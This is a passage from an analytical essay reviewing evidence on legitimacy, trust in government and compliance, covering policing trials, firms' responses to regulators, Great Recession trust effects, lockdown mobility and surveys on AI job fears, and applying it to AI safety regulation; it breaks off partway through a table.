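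If that is right, beliefs that took a lifetime to form might survive one round of layoffs caused by AI. But a government that lost the public's respect over many years could not win it back by sending out more courteous officials.

Nagin and Telep also doubt that fair policing reduces theft and violence, because laws against these crimes have lasting legitimacy of their own. That argument applies less to a duty to report AI incidents, which lacks that legitimacy. Nagin and Telep still favour fair policing for its own sake.

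### Trials of fairer policing

Telep later helped run the kind of trial that the 2017 dispute had shown was missing. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022), Weisburd, Telep and colleagues gave officers intensive training in fair treatment and compared their work with standard policing at high-crime places in three American cities. Trained officers behaved more fairly and made fewer arrests. Residents had better views of the police on harassment and violence, and crime fell.

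This is the best evidence that fairer treatment can change behaviour, but it doesn't show why. Residents might have obeyed the law more because they felt a duty to. They might also have been more willing to call the police, which would have deterred offenders who had no respect for the police. Residents could also think that officers are less violent without thinking that officers have a right to give orders.

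Other trials also found more compliance without establishing that legitimacy had produced it. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises a systematic review of 28 studies of police training. The odds of people reporting that they complied and cooperated were 1.62 times as high with officers in the fair-treatment groups as with those in the comparison groups. If half of people would have complied anyway, that would raise the share to 62 per cent; if 90 per cent would have, to only about 94 per cent. The estimate for legitimacy was similar, at 1.58, but it came from just seven evaluations and was not statistically significant.

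Reviews of this sort also combine very different interventions. *Procedural justice and police legitimacy* accepted any programme of dialogue with citizens that used at least one element of fair treatment. Training in Greater Manchester taught officers to use people's names, show empathy and avoid words such as "obviously". The programmes probably did not all have the same effect. *Police stops to reduce crime* found too few comparisons to conclude that respectful treatment could offset the harm that street stops do to the people stopped.

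Pósch (2018), in *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, tried to find out which beliefs connect fair treatment to behaviour. He used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through a particular belief. His data came from a randomised trial of Scottish policing and five experiments with people recruited online in Britain and the United States. He concluded that fair treatment affected compliance with the law through a felt duty to obey, and willingness to cooperate through a sense of sharing the police's values.

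If Pósch's distinction holds for AI, a manager may need only a sense of duty to file a required report, but an engineer who volunteers information may also need to believe that the regulator cares about the right things. The evidence for the distinction is limited. The Scottish police did not carry out their trial as planned, and online experiments rely on participants' self-reports. Researchers can also randomly assign fair treatment more easily than a sense of duty, so some other belief might explain the result.

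All these trials test whether better treatment makes people more compliant, but the fear about AI is that authorities will lose legitimacy. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* comes closer to testing that. People who morally agreed with a punished act saw the authority that punished it as less legitimate and were less willing to obey the law. Earlier research on moral conviction suggested that this could happen even when the authority had followed fair procedures. If a government punished displaced workers for a protest that much of the public supported, people might become less willing to follow unrelated laws. But the study again measured stated intentions, and many people who express anger at the law still obey it.

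### The likely size of the effect

Stated intentions probably exaggerate how much a loss of legitimacy would reduce compliance. In the 44-country experiment, trust changed students' general promises of honesty by about 0.7 standard deviations when enforcement was weak. It changed their answers about specific opportunities to cheat by only about 0.3, and those answers were still intentions. The American tax returns suggest that attitudes towards government affect real behaviour, but the returns cover one kind of obligation in one country.

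Walters and Bolger's path estimates for legitimacy and compliance are 0.115 in all samples and 0.215 in the longitudinal ones. Suppose that 90 per cent of people obey a rule, that their inclination to obey follows a bell curve, and that legitimacy falls by a full standard deviation. The average person would then respect the authority as little as someone in the lowest sixth of the population does now. If the estimates measured a causal effect, the share of people breaking the rule would rise from 10 per cent to roughly 12 to 14 per cent.

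The real effect could be smaller, because upbringing and personality may account for part of the correlation. It could also be larger, because short questionnaires measure legitimacy imperfectly and such errors usually weaken correlations. With an effect of this size, at least 86 per cent of people would still obey, but the extra violations would matter to a regulator already short of staff. If it could bring only as many cases as before, each violator's chance of punishment would fall by 18 to 30 per cent.

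## What makes companies comply with regulators?

Most of the evidence on legitimacy and compliance comes from studies of individuals, but laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to companies. Research on firms suggests that managers' opinions of the government often affect compliance less than their bosses, budgets, customers and lawyers do.

### Managers' views of the authorities

*Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* (Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, 2018) tested Tyler's theory on American professionals with environmental responsibilities at work. About 12 per cent of the people contacted responded, a total of 717. Each read up to three short stories in which a manager made an environmental decision, and estimated the chance that they would do the same. The researchers randomly varied details such as whether the company was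 losing money.

The manager broke the law in three of the stories, by ignoring an environmental agency's compliance order, ignoring the labelling rules for hazardous waste, or deliberately releasing a toxic substance into a local waterway. In two others, the manager did more than the law required, by keeping emissions 40 per cent below the limit or improving security around toxic chemicals. Respondents also answered general questions about legitimacy and fair treatment, such as whether people should obey a law they think is wrong.

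These attitudes predicted very little. Rorie and colleagues tested eight of them against each of the three offences, and only three of the 24 results were statistically significant, all for ignoring the compliance order. People who believed in obeying even laws they disagreed with were less willing to ignore the order, but they were not clearly more or less willing to mislabel waste or release the toxic substance. Among the stories about exceeding the law, there was an effect only in the one about security, where people who thought regulators should let others defend their behaviour were more willing to improve security.

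Rorie and colleagues conclude that legitimacy and fair treatment affect managers mainly when a company is in direct contact with government agencies, as it is under a compliance order or a counterterrorism measure. But they reached this interpretation after seeing the results, and they did not vary or measure the amount of contact. Another possible explanation is that releasing poison into a river is obviously harmful, so a manager can refuse to do it without respecting the regulator, whereas the main objection to ignoring an order is that it defies an authority. Under either explanation, legitimacy could matter when an AI regulator orders a company to hand over its test results.

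A superior's request had a more consistent effect, making people more likely to go along with the decision in four of the five stories. If AI companies work the same way, a chief executive's opinion of the regulator could matter more than the opinions of hundreds of engineers. The perceived chance of formal punishment, by contrast, predicted none of the three offences. With only about 300 responses to each of these stories and more than 30 variables to test, some results were hard to explain. For example, people were more willing to ignore the order if the company had dismissed someone for similar behaviour.

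In a small firm, the owner's opinions can affect the firm's behaviour more directly. Giese and Heinemann-Heile surveyed 543 owner-managers of German craft businesses for *Firms' Perception of a Fair Tax Burden* (2024, revised 2026). German towns set their own business tax rates. On average, the owners thought 9 per cent would be fair, while the actual rate averaged about 14 per cent. Owners who trusted their town to handle the revenue responsibly accepted higher rates, by about one percentage point for each standard deviation of trust.

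The survey was anonymous, so Giese and Heinemann-Heile compared its results with the accounts of about 160 other small firms in the same towns. In towns where the surveyed owners thought a higher tax rate was fair, the other firms paid a larger share of their profits in tax. They describe the difference as 13 per cent less tax avoidance in their summary, and as a 22 per cent higher effective tax rate in their results.

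Among towns with similar views of a fair tax rate, firms in more trusting towns paid less tax, a result the study doesn't discuss. Their effective rate was about 3.5 percentage points lower for each additional point of trust on a six-point scale. Trusting owners also accept higher rates, but by the study's estimates this would offset less than one of those 3.5 percentage points. The study therefore links a sense of fairness to paying more tax, but gives no evidence that trust has the same effect. A low effective rate can also come from legal tax planning.

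### Inspections and fines

For *Motivating Management* (2004), Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan interviewed managers at 34 electroplating and chemical companies in Washington State and Ohio. The electroplating companies, which coat metal parts, had a median of 32 employees. Managers at all of them credited regulation or its enforcement with making their industry much cleaner over the previous 10 to 15 years.

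The electroplaters feared punishment, but they didn't weigh the size of a fine against the chance of being caught, the way Becker's model assumes companies do. News of a penalty at another company rarely changed what they did, and 11 of the 17 called it relatively unimportant. They took it for granted that a company that broke the rules would eventually be caught. Sixty per cent thought they had to comply or close. Inspectors visited every plant at least once a year, and almost half the companies mentioned past violations, penalties or threats of closure. Years of steady enforcement had persuaded managers that there was no point in debating whether to comply, an effect Gunningham and colleagues call "implicit general deterrence".

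Penalties against other companies reassured managers that their competitors weren't gaining an advantage by cheating. This is close to Levi's account of why people pay taxes. Most electroplaters expected to keep running the equipment they already had if enforcement stopped, but they thought some other companies would stop complying. One manager said that before writing a cheque for $80,000 or $90,000, "you'd look at what some of the other people are doing".

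Fines worried small companies more than large ones. Six of the nine small and medium-sized chemical companies said that fines or prison sentences had affected their behaviour, but most of the large ones thought these penalties had little effect. Over a third of electroplaters said that inspections had prompted particular improvements, compared with only one of the 17 chemical companies. Most of the large chemical companies did not fear inspections because they were already doing more than the law required.

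These interviews probably give a flattering picture. About as many companies refused to take part as agreed. Almost half of the managers said they comply because it is the right thing to do, which is easy to tell an interviewer.

*Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations* (Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 35 studies from a wider range of industries and counted how many found that a regulator's action was associated with more compliance, or with ethical behaviour beyond what the law required.

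| Regulator's action | Studies that found an improvement |
|---|---|
| Inspections | 6 of 9 |
| Sanctions, such as fines | 6 of 12 |
| Naming offenders publicly | 2 of 2 |
| Cooperation, in studies of cooperation alone | 2 of 2 |

Eight other studies compared cooperation with deterrence. Four found similar effects, three found deterrence more effective and one found cooperation more effective. In the successful forms of cooperation, regulators usually worked closely with companies, for example by deciding with them how a rule should apply. Sending companies information was less useful.

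All eight studies of managers' personal commitment, including a felt duty to obey the law, linked it to better behaviour. These findings support theories of duty more than Rorie and colleagues' results do. But managers who lose trust in the government might still feel a duty to obey the law.

The review counts a tiny effect the same as a large one, and only three of the 35 studies were experiments. Regulators also tend to inspect companies they already suspect, which can make inspections look less effective than they are. The Dutch financial regulator paid for 80 per cent of the research and employs several of the reviewers, who may have an interest in showing that regulators can be effective. The review also includes studies by Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, so it is only partly independent confirmation of their findings.

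### Public acceptance

Large chemical companies feared bad publicity much more than fines. One manager said that a fine leads the public to think a company is running its plant badly and to stop wanting it in their community. Managers in such industries often talk about protecting their "social licence", meaning that local communities and the wider public accept the company and its activities.

In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) studied the effects of social licence at 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On average, the mills released only 37 per cent of the water pollution their permits allowed, even though competition was intense, profits were unreliable and customers would rarely choose a mill for its greener products. One mill manager said, "We have to continuously convince the public we have a right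 to exist."

Public disapproval can cost a company money. Customers may leave, neighbours may sue or oppose a planned expansion, and campaigners may persuade politicians to tighten the rules. The environmental manager of one American mill said activists had done far more than the slow-moving federal regulator to hold companies accountable for pollution. The threat of a lawsuit also helped this manager argue within the company for improvements.

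But public pressure worked alongside strict laws. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009), in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, recall that the pulp mills rarely made very expensive improvements unless a law required them or soon would. Once started, the mills often did more than the law demanded.

The 2009 study mainly examined trucking, where public pressure had little or no effect. The researchers visited 16 small and medium-sized trucking companies in California and Texas, and estimated that some produced more than twenty times as much pollution as others. The differences came mainly from costs and the kind of business each company did. A new truck with a cleaner engine could cost $150,000, profit margins were thin, and no law yet required these companies to buy one. Communities and environmental campaigners gave them little attention.

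Truckers ignored public opinion, and their low visibility seems to have mattered more than competition, which the pulp mills also faced plenty of. Thornton and colleagues note that UPS, FedEx and Wal-Mart, which run large fleets under famous names, did much more to reduce truck pollution than the law required. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, based on interviews at 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, likewise describes social pressure as generally weak and ordinary regulation as essential. The comparison between mills and truckers is still loose, because the mills had strict permits as well as watchful neighbours and the truckers had neither.

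### What carries over to frontier developers

Frontier developers are much more like large chemical companies than small truckers. They are well known, they can afford to comply, and they need customers, skilled staff and permission to build data centres. Publicity about a violation would probably worry them more than a modest fine. Because there are so few of them, a regulator can deal with each one in person. If Rorie and colleagues are right about direct contact, fair treatment by officials should matter more to these developers than to the thousands of businesses that use AI and never meet a regulator.

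AI developers probably also need reassurance about their competitors, perhaps even more than pulp mills do. A pulp mill can keep selling pulp while it installs better filters, whereas an AI developer may have to delay its product to finish testing it.

The electroplaters' belief that they would always be caught is less likely to carry over to AI companies. It came from years of visits by inspectors who could sample the water and look for leaking tanks. A new AI regulator has no such history, and collecting documents will not be enough to create one. Large companies can also resist enforcement in ways that small ones can't. A manager at a small chemical company thought a big competitor's lawyers could stall a case for years. In five of the eight studies of company size that Ishwardat and colleagues reviewed, larger organisations were less likely to comply.

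Concern for reputation is also a weak motive to comply when a company can hide what it does. An AI company's customers would not notice a skipped safety test the way a pulp mill's neighbours notice its fumes. Volkswagen had a famous name to protect, yet it fitted diesel cars with software that let them pass emissions tests while producing up to forty times more pollution on the road.

Chemical companies set up their own safety programme, Responsible Care, after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Seven of the 17 chemical companies that Gunningham and colleagues interviewed gave the programme some credit for the industry's improvement, but they rarely mentioned it when explaining why they had taken a specific measure. AI executives might also talk about voluntary commitments more than their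 companies act on them, especially as no AI accident has yet frightened the industry as Bhopal frightened chemical companies.

Gunningham and colleagues also could not tell whether large companies would need more legal pressure to behave as well if they ran short of cash. Frontier developers have raised enormous sums but spend them quickly, so their present wealth does not guarantee good behaviour.

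The German tax results are probably the least relevant to these developers, because the owner of a small firm can act on a personal grievance in a way that a manager answering to a board cannot. A frontier developer whose founder still controls it might be an exception.

### How public anger can strengthen compliance

Public anger about AI could make companies more careful even while trust in government falls. A company's reasons to comply include the expected fine, its managers' sense of duty, and the loss it would suffer if the public found out about a violation. This last amount is the chance of exposure, q, multiplied by the damage, L. The company complies if

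expected fine + duty + qL ≥ cost of complying

In the earlier example with 50 violators, companies stopped complying when their managers' sense of duty fell to 2, because that plus the expected fine of 6 was less than the 10 it cost to comply. Suppose people are so angry with AI companies that an exposed violation would cost a company 40 in lost customers, staff and building permits. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the expected loss, qL, is 4. The total rises to 12, and the company complies again despite its managers' weaker sense of duty. But if the company can reduce the chance of exposure to one in fifty, qL is only 0.8 and the total is 8.8, so it breaks the rule.

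Anger about jobs would give AI companies more reason to follow safety rules only if it extended to safety. People who have lost work to AI may boycott a company for replacing its staff but not care whether it filed an incident report on time. The company would then have a strong reason to avoid announcing layoffs but no new reason to test its models.

Fear of publicity can weaken a rule that requires companies to report their own safety incidents, because a company that expects public anger has more reason to conceal one. In the chemical industry, a public register called the Toxics Release Inventory gave outsiders figures on companies' emissions. An AI regulator would need a comparable source of information, such as independent testers or employees willing to report a concealed accident.

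A complete loss of trust in regulators could also weaken public pressure. The large chemical companies feared fines because people treated a fine as evidence of a badly run plant. If people thought the regulator was corrupt or incompetent, they might not believe its findings, and a company could dismiss a fine as political. Public anger would then restrain the company only if journalists, courts or independent experts could still convince people it had done something wrong.

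## Economic shocks, loss of trust and later compliance

AI has so far put few people out of work compared with a recession, so researchers have to study other shocks to learn how large job losses affect trust and how people behave after they lose trust. The most useful one is the Great Recession, which followed the financial crisis of 2007–08.

### Job losses from AI so far

Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent because the labour force shrank by about 178,000, bringing its decline over the year to 1 million. These figures don't show whether AI contributed to that decline. Heavy investment in AI did help manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

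Layoff announcements give a more direct count. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas records how many jobs US employers say they will cut, and why. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 692,510 announced cuts from January to November 2026, 41 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of them, or 21 per cent, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. In November alone the share was 28 per cent, and technology companies no longer dominated the cuts.

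Employers supply the reasons for the cuts themselves, and a company may credit AI rather than admit that sales are weak. Some of the cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. But the count also leaves out people whom companies would have hired if AI hadn't done the work.

Several researchers have looked for an effect of AI on employment and not found one. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied recent US graduates, whom many people expected AI to hurt first. In the summer of 2026, unemployment among these graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young workers without a degree. The result was the same when the study included people who said they wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment.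 An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

There are some signs that AI is affecting employment in particular industries. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis that found higher unemployment in professional industries more exposed to AI, such as finance and telecommunications. But the analysis found only a correlation and covered only the United States.

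The Great Recession was a far larger shock. Unemployment in the European Union rose from 7 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2013. The same four-point rise in the United States, which has a labour force of roughly 170 million, would put nearly 7 million people out of work, almost 50 times the number of job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2026.

### What the recession did to trust

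*The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (Algan, Guriev and colleagues, 2017) compared European regions that the recession hit hard with those it hit lightly. Regions differed widely even within countries. In 2012–15, unemployment was 6 to 7 per cent in parts of northern Italy and above 20 per cent in parts of the south.

A simple comparison of regions could mislead, because something else might have damaged both jobs and trust in the worst-hit ones. Algan and colleagues therefore predicted each region's unemployment from the share of its economy in construction, an industry that collapsed along with the property market. They then tested whether predicted unemployment was associated with changes in votes and attitudes. A corruption scandal that drove away employers and damaged trust would distort the result only if such scandals were more likely in regions with a lot of construction.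 Algan and colleagues found no significant link between construction and perceived corruption in a 2004 survey. They accept that no test can rule out every other way construction might have influenced politics.

Where unemployment rose, people trusted the European Parliament, their national parliaments and the courts less. Trust in the police did not fall significantly. Trust between people fell only slightly, and in some estimates not at all. Europeans who lived through the recession seem to have blamed politicians and institutions much more than one another.

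Each extra percentage point of unemployment also raised the vote for anti-establishment parties by 2 to 4 points, though comparing averages before and after the crisis gives a lower estimate of 1.3 to 2.4 points. Algan and colleagues found that votes followed the change in unemployment rather than its level. A country used to 4 per cent unemployment might therefore react strongly if the rate doubled, even though 8 per cent would be only slightly above the EU's rate before the recession.

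Unemployment in the recession hit young people harder, but older generations lost more trust. The link between unemployment and distrust was stronger among people without a degree. AI may threaten graduates' jobs more than the recession did, so this difference by education might not recur.

Like the police, who did not lose trust, an AI regulator enforces rules that politicians wrote, so people might not blame it for a bad economy. But the courts also enforce such rules, and they did lose trust.

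Layoffs confined to one area seem to damage trust less than a national slump. Stevenson and Wolfers, in *Trust in Public Institutions Over the Business Cycle*, found that Americans' trust in institutions rises and falls with the economy. Across countries, confidence fell most where unemployment had grown most, particularly confidence in government and the financial sector. They found the same pattern across US states, but shocks that hit only one state had much smaller effects. Perhaps people judge national institutions by how the whole country is doing, or perhaps the financial crisis reduced trust for reasons that had little to do with jobs, such as the bank bailouts. In either case, AI layoffs in a few cities would do less damage than the European estimates suggest.

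### Votes after layoffs

Job losses can also affect AI rules through elections. Algan and colleagues cite several studies of job losses caused by competition from Chinese imports. These losses are more like those from automation than recession losses are, because the jobs are less likely to come back. In the United States, the counties most affected by this competition were more likely to vote for Donald Trump. Regions of the EU exposed to it gave more support to right-wing nationalist parties.

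A newer American study, *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026), found a shift in the other direction. The researchers collected about 85,000 notices of mass layoffs and plant closures, which US law requires employers with at least 100 workers to issue 60 days in advance. They matched each county that had a large layoff with up to four similar counties in the same state, then compared how they voted between 1996 and 2024. The typical layoff affected 206 workers, or 1.1 per cent of the local labour force.

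After a large layoff notice, the share of a county's voting-age citizens who voted Republican fell by 0.32 percentage points, and the share who voted Democratic rose by 0.18 points. Turnout fell by 0.14 points. Surveys suggest that some Republican-leaning voters stayed at home and more Democratic-leaning ones turned out, while few people switched parties.

These changes rarely affected who won, and Hernandez Martinez and colleagues found no clear sign that voters punished the politicians in office. The results were similar when the researchers left out manufacturing, which makes the findings more relevant to AI, since many of the jobs it threatens are in offices. The study measured the effect of announced job cuts, which employers sometimes cancel or delay.

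In Sweden, by contrast, a study that also used layoff notices found that votes moved to the right, so similar job losses can evidently help different parties in different countries. None of these studies measured whether people kept obeying the law.

### Regions that lost trust and stayed at home

Aghajanian, Caeiro and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing the whole argument in *Ask not what your country can do for you*. They studied 138 regions in 16 European countries to see whether those that lost trust during the Great Recession behaved differently when governments imposed burdensome stay-at-home orders in 2020, more than a decade later.

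Lost trust could have affected behaviour in either direction. People who had lived through spending cuts might have kept going out because they didn't believe the government would support them if they stopped working. Or they might have decided that the government couldn't protect them from the virus and that they had to protect themselves.

The study has two stages. In the first, Aghajanian and colleagues used attitude surveys from 2002 to 2018 to estimate how much more mistrust grew in regions that had depended on construction. Leaving out the control variables, the equation is

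mistrust = β × c + δ × (c × after)

where c is construction's share of the regional economy before the crisis, and "after" is 1 for surveys from 2009 onwards and 0 for earlier ones. The coefficient β describes how mistrust varied with construction before the crisis, and δ describes how this relationship changed afterwards. The predicted increase in a region's mistrust is therefore δ × c.

Mistrust of parliaments, politicians, political parties and the legal system rose more in regions that relied more on construction, but mistrust of the police did not. For political institutions as a group, δ was 3.79 standard deviations, which makes sense if c, the construction share, runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, mistrust rose by about 0.19 standard deviations more in a region where construction made up 12 per cent of the economy than in one where it made up 7 per cent. Aghajanian and colleagues instead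 describe δ as the effect of one extra percentage point of construction, which would be impossibly large.

In the second stage, they used location data from Google to measure how much people in each region moved around from February 2020 until their country first relaxed its restrictions. They tested whether movement after 15 March, when lockdowns were spreading across Europe, fell further in regions with a larger predicted increase in mistrust. Their model accounted for the previous day's movement, recent deaths from COVID-19, and regional differences such as education and the share of jobs people could do from home.

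Movement did fall further in those regions. For the region with five extra percentage points of construction, the estimates imply that visits to shops and places of recreation fell by about 3 percentage points more, visits to grocery stores and pharmacies fell by 9 points more, and time at home rose by 1.5 points more. Some of this difference arose because people in construction regions had been moving around more than others before the lockdown. Once it began, their visits to shops and places of recreation were only about 1 point lower than elsewhere.

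### Self-protection or obedience

Aghajanian and colleagues think people stayed at home to protect themselves and not because they respected the government's orders. The pattern of trips supports this, because the extra reduction was largest for grocery stores, pharmacies and parks, which people could mostly still visit legally.

The results also changed with the strictness of the rules, measured on an index from 0 to 100. Regions with larger increases in mistrust reduced their visits to shops less than other regions did when the index was below about 70, and more when it was above. At about that level, most governments had banned gatherings of more than ten people. Aghajanian and colleagues point out that governments imposed the strictest rules where the pandemic was worst, so residents there had the most to fear. Deterrence might also explain part of the change, because strict lockdowns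 brought police checks and fines in many countries.

The effect had disappeared by the second wave of infections, in the autumn of 2020, when regions no longer differed significantly in trips outside the home. People in the regions with larger increases in mistrust now spent slightly less time at home than people elsewhere, although the evidence for this was weak. By then they knew more about the virus and had other ways to protect themselves, so if fear had kept them at home in the spring, we would expect a weaker effect in the autumn. Aghajanian and colleagues also suggest that lost trust may have made people tire of government guidance sooner.

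The researchers tested other explanations and found that the result did not depend on how quickly a region's unemployment had recovered, how willing its residents were to take risks, or how much they had trusted institutions before the crisis. Removing any single region made no difference. But the estimates became much less precise when the researchers allowed for the possibility that regions within a country behaved alike.

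A more serious weakness is that the second stage uses the predicted increase in mistrust, δ × c, rather than the increase that surveys recorded in each region. This prediction is just construction's share of the economy multiplied by a constant. Multiplying the estimates from the two stages shows the consequence for visits to shops and places of recreation.

| Attitude | Stage 1: effect of construction on the attitude | Stage 2: effect of the predicted attitude on visits | Product |
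|---|---|---|---|
| Mistrust of other people | 1.58 | −33.2 | −52 |
| Mistrust of the legal system | 2.36 | −22.2 | −52 |
| Mistrust of parliament | 4.48 | −11.7 | −52 |
| Dissatisfaction with democracy | 5.73 | −9.13 | −52 |

The product is the same in every row because each row expresses the same relationship between construction and visits in different units. Aghajanian and colleagues report that mistrust of other people had a larger effect than mistrust of institutions, but the figure is larger only because the crisis changed that attitude less. Their data cannot show which attitude mattered, or whether any did. People in regions that depended on construction might have stayed at home more because the crisis had left them with less money to spend or worse hospitals.

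The location data also have a gap, because Google records only people who have switched on their location history, and distrustful people may be less likely to do so. Aghajanian and colleagues think this makes their estimate too low, but it would make the estimate too high if the missing people were the ones ignoring the lockdown.

Where the predicted increase in mistrust was larger, more people also voted for populist and radical-left parties in the national elections of 2013 to 2017, but protests did not increase significantly. People in a region can therefore reject the parties that usually govern and, a few years later, stay at home more than people in neighbouring regions during a lockdown. If the same applied to AI rules, political support could collapse while most people continued to comply.

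### Low trust and pandemic rules

Aghajanian and colleagues summarise four other studies of the pandemic that linked distrust to worse compliance. Bargain and Aminjonov found that people in European regions with high trust in institutions reduced their non-essential trips more than people in low-trust regions did. Brodeur and colleagues found a similar pattern in American counties for trust between people. The other two studies found more voluntary distancing in places with a stronger civic culture.

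These studies compare places by how much people trusted institutions or one another, whereas Aghajanian and colleagues estimated the effect of a loss of trust. In their data, people in regions with high mistrust in 2018 reduced their visits to shops and places of recreation less than people in other regions, but people in regions with a large predicted increase in mistrust reduced them more.

The two patterns may both hold if long-standing trust makes people willing to follow official advice, while a recent disappointment leads them to look after themselves. Or high-trust and low-trust places may have behaved differently for other reasons, such as wealth or the number of people who could work from home. Mistrust also grew most in regions where it was already high, and almost all of the extra reduction in movement came from those regions. There is little evidence about what a sudden loss of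 trust would do in a country like Denmark, where most people trust the government.

None of these studies measured obedience directly. Phone location data shows that people stayed at home but not why. The motive matters less in a pandemic, since staying at home slows the virus regardless, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether people will follow a rule that doesn't protect them.

### Rules that bring no benefit to those who obey

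Staying at home in the spring of 2020 protected the person who did it, so people had a reason to comply even if they despised the government. Losing trust might even have strengthened that reason, because someone who expects no help from the state has more to fear from falling ill. A person complies if

expected fine + duty + private benefit ≥ cost of complying

Suppose that complying with a lockdown costs someone 10, the expected fine is 4, their sense of duty is worth 3 and the protection from illness is worth 4. The reasons to comply total 11, which exceeds the cost, so they stay at home. After a loss of trust, duty falls to 1, but they now value the protection at 7 because they doubt the hospitals will cope. The total rises to 12, so they still comply. For a rule with the same cost, no private benefit and an expected fine of 8, the same fall in duty lowers the total from 11 to 9, so the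 person stops complying.

Distrust may therefore do the most harm where obeying a rule doesn't benefit the individual. This hypothesis has a narrow basis, one study of lockdowns, but it fits other evidence. A taxpayer gains almost nothing by paying income tax in full, and American taxpayers reported their income less honestly when the president came from the party they opposed.

AI rules differ in how much they benefit the people and companies that have to follow them. No one has measured these benefits, so the table gives only a rough judgement.

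| What the rule requires | What the person or company gains by obeying | Likely effect of distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Protect a model's trained parameters from theft | Keeps a valuable asset away from rivals | Small |
| Check that a product works reliably | Keeps customers and avoids lawsuits | Small |
| Test whether a model could help someone build a weapon | Little, because most victims would be outsiders | Larger |
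| Report a safety incident to a regulator | Little, and the report may bring bad publicity | Larger |
| Tell job applicants that AI screened them | Little, and some may complain | Larger |
| Leave the safeguards on a downloaded model in place | Often nothing | Larger |

Several of the rules that matter most for safety are in the lower part of the table. Incident reports and tests for dangerous abilities exist mainly to protect people outside the company, so governments have to require them. A company benefits somewhat from preventing a disaster that would ruin its reputation, but it may judge that a disaster is unlikely or that nobody would trace it to its model.

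Only some of the people these rules cover are likely to have lost trust because of job losses. Most managers of frontier developers aren't among them, but the owner of a small business in a depressed town might be. If that owner uses AI to screen job applicants, the business gains nothing by telling them. Unemployed people who run a model on their own computers likewise gain nothing by leaving its safeguards in place.

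People who distrust AI regulators can also protect themselves in ways that do not improve compliance, such as refusing to use AI products or keeping their children away from them. People who stayed at home out of fear during the lockdowns also reduced the risk to others, but avoiding AI does not stop anyone else from using it to cause harm.

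## Surveys and experiments on AI, jobs and trust in government

Few people have lost work to AI so far, but many expect others to, and that expectation alone might reduce their trust in government. Researchers have looked for this effect in surveys that compare people's forecasts for jobs with their political views. They have also run experiments in which people read about a future shaped by AI and then answer questions about politics.

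### Expecting AI to replace workers

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. On the whole, people thought AI was more likely to replace jobs than create them. Those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less involved in the politics of technology, such as public discussions about it. This was still true after the researchers accounted for people's political views, attitudes to technology and social background.

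In 2021, respondents were only mildly pessimistic on average, with a mean answer of 3.16 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so most respondents were judging a technology they had hardly used.

To test whether pessimism about jobs causes political dissatisfaction, Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Participants read about a future in which AI replaces human labour or one in which it creates new jobs. In both countries, those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. ScienceBlog calls the effect on trust in the UK "very large". In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers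 reported the same pattern among 400 Americans.

This effect is hard to interpret because it is the difference between the two scenarios. Suppose people normally rate their trust in democracy at 5 out of 10. The difference would be one point if the bleak scenario lowered trust to 4 and the hopeful one left it at 5, but also if the bleak scenario left it at 5 and the hopeful one raised it to 6. Only a comparison with people who read neither scenario could show whether the prospect of job losses reduces trust.

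It's also unclear whose trust eroded. *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), a press release from Granulo's university, LMU Munich, describes the result as lower trust in democratic institutions. But "erosion of trust" could also mean that participants expected such a future to damage trust in democracy. People can believe that mass unemployment would be bad for democracy without trusting their own government any less today. If the question asked for such a prediction, a very large effect would not be surprising.

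The drop in willingness to engage politically may matter more for AI rules, because disclosure laws such as SB 53 depend on public pressure. Granulo and colleagues did not study why the bleak scenario had this effect. Raff said the question needs further research, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*.

### Experiments with a neutral group

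Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, included the neutral comparison. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. About 3,300 read no message. The others read a short optimistic, pessimistic or balanced speech about automation and AI by an invented politician. In the pessimistic speech, the politician warned of fewer jobs, lower wages and gains going to "tech tycoons", then promised policies to protect workers.

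Even among people who read no speech, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. Battiston and colleagues then offered everyone a choice of three Change.org petitions, one matching each speech. The table shows how each speech changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with the group that read nothing.

| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
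|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
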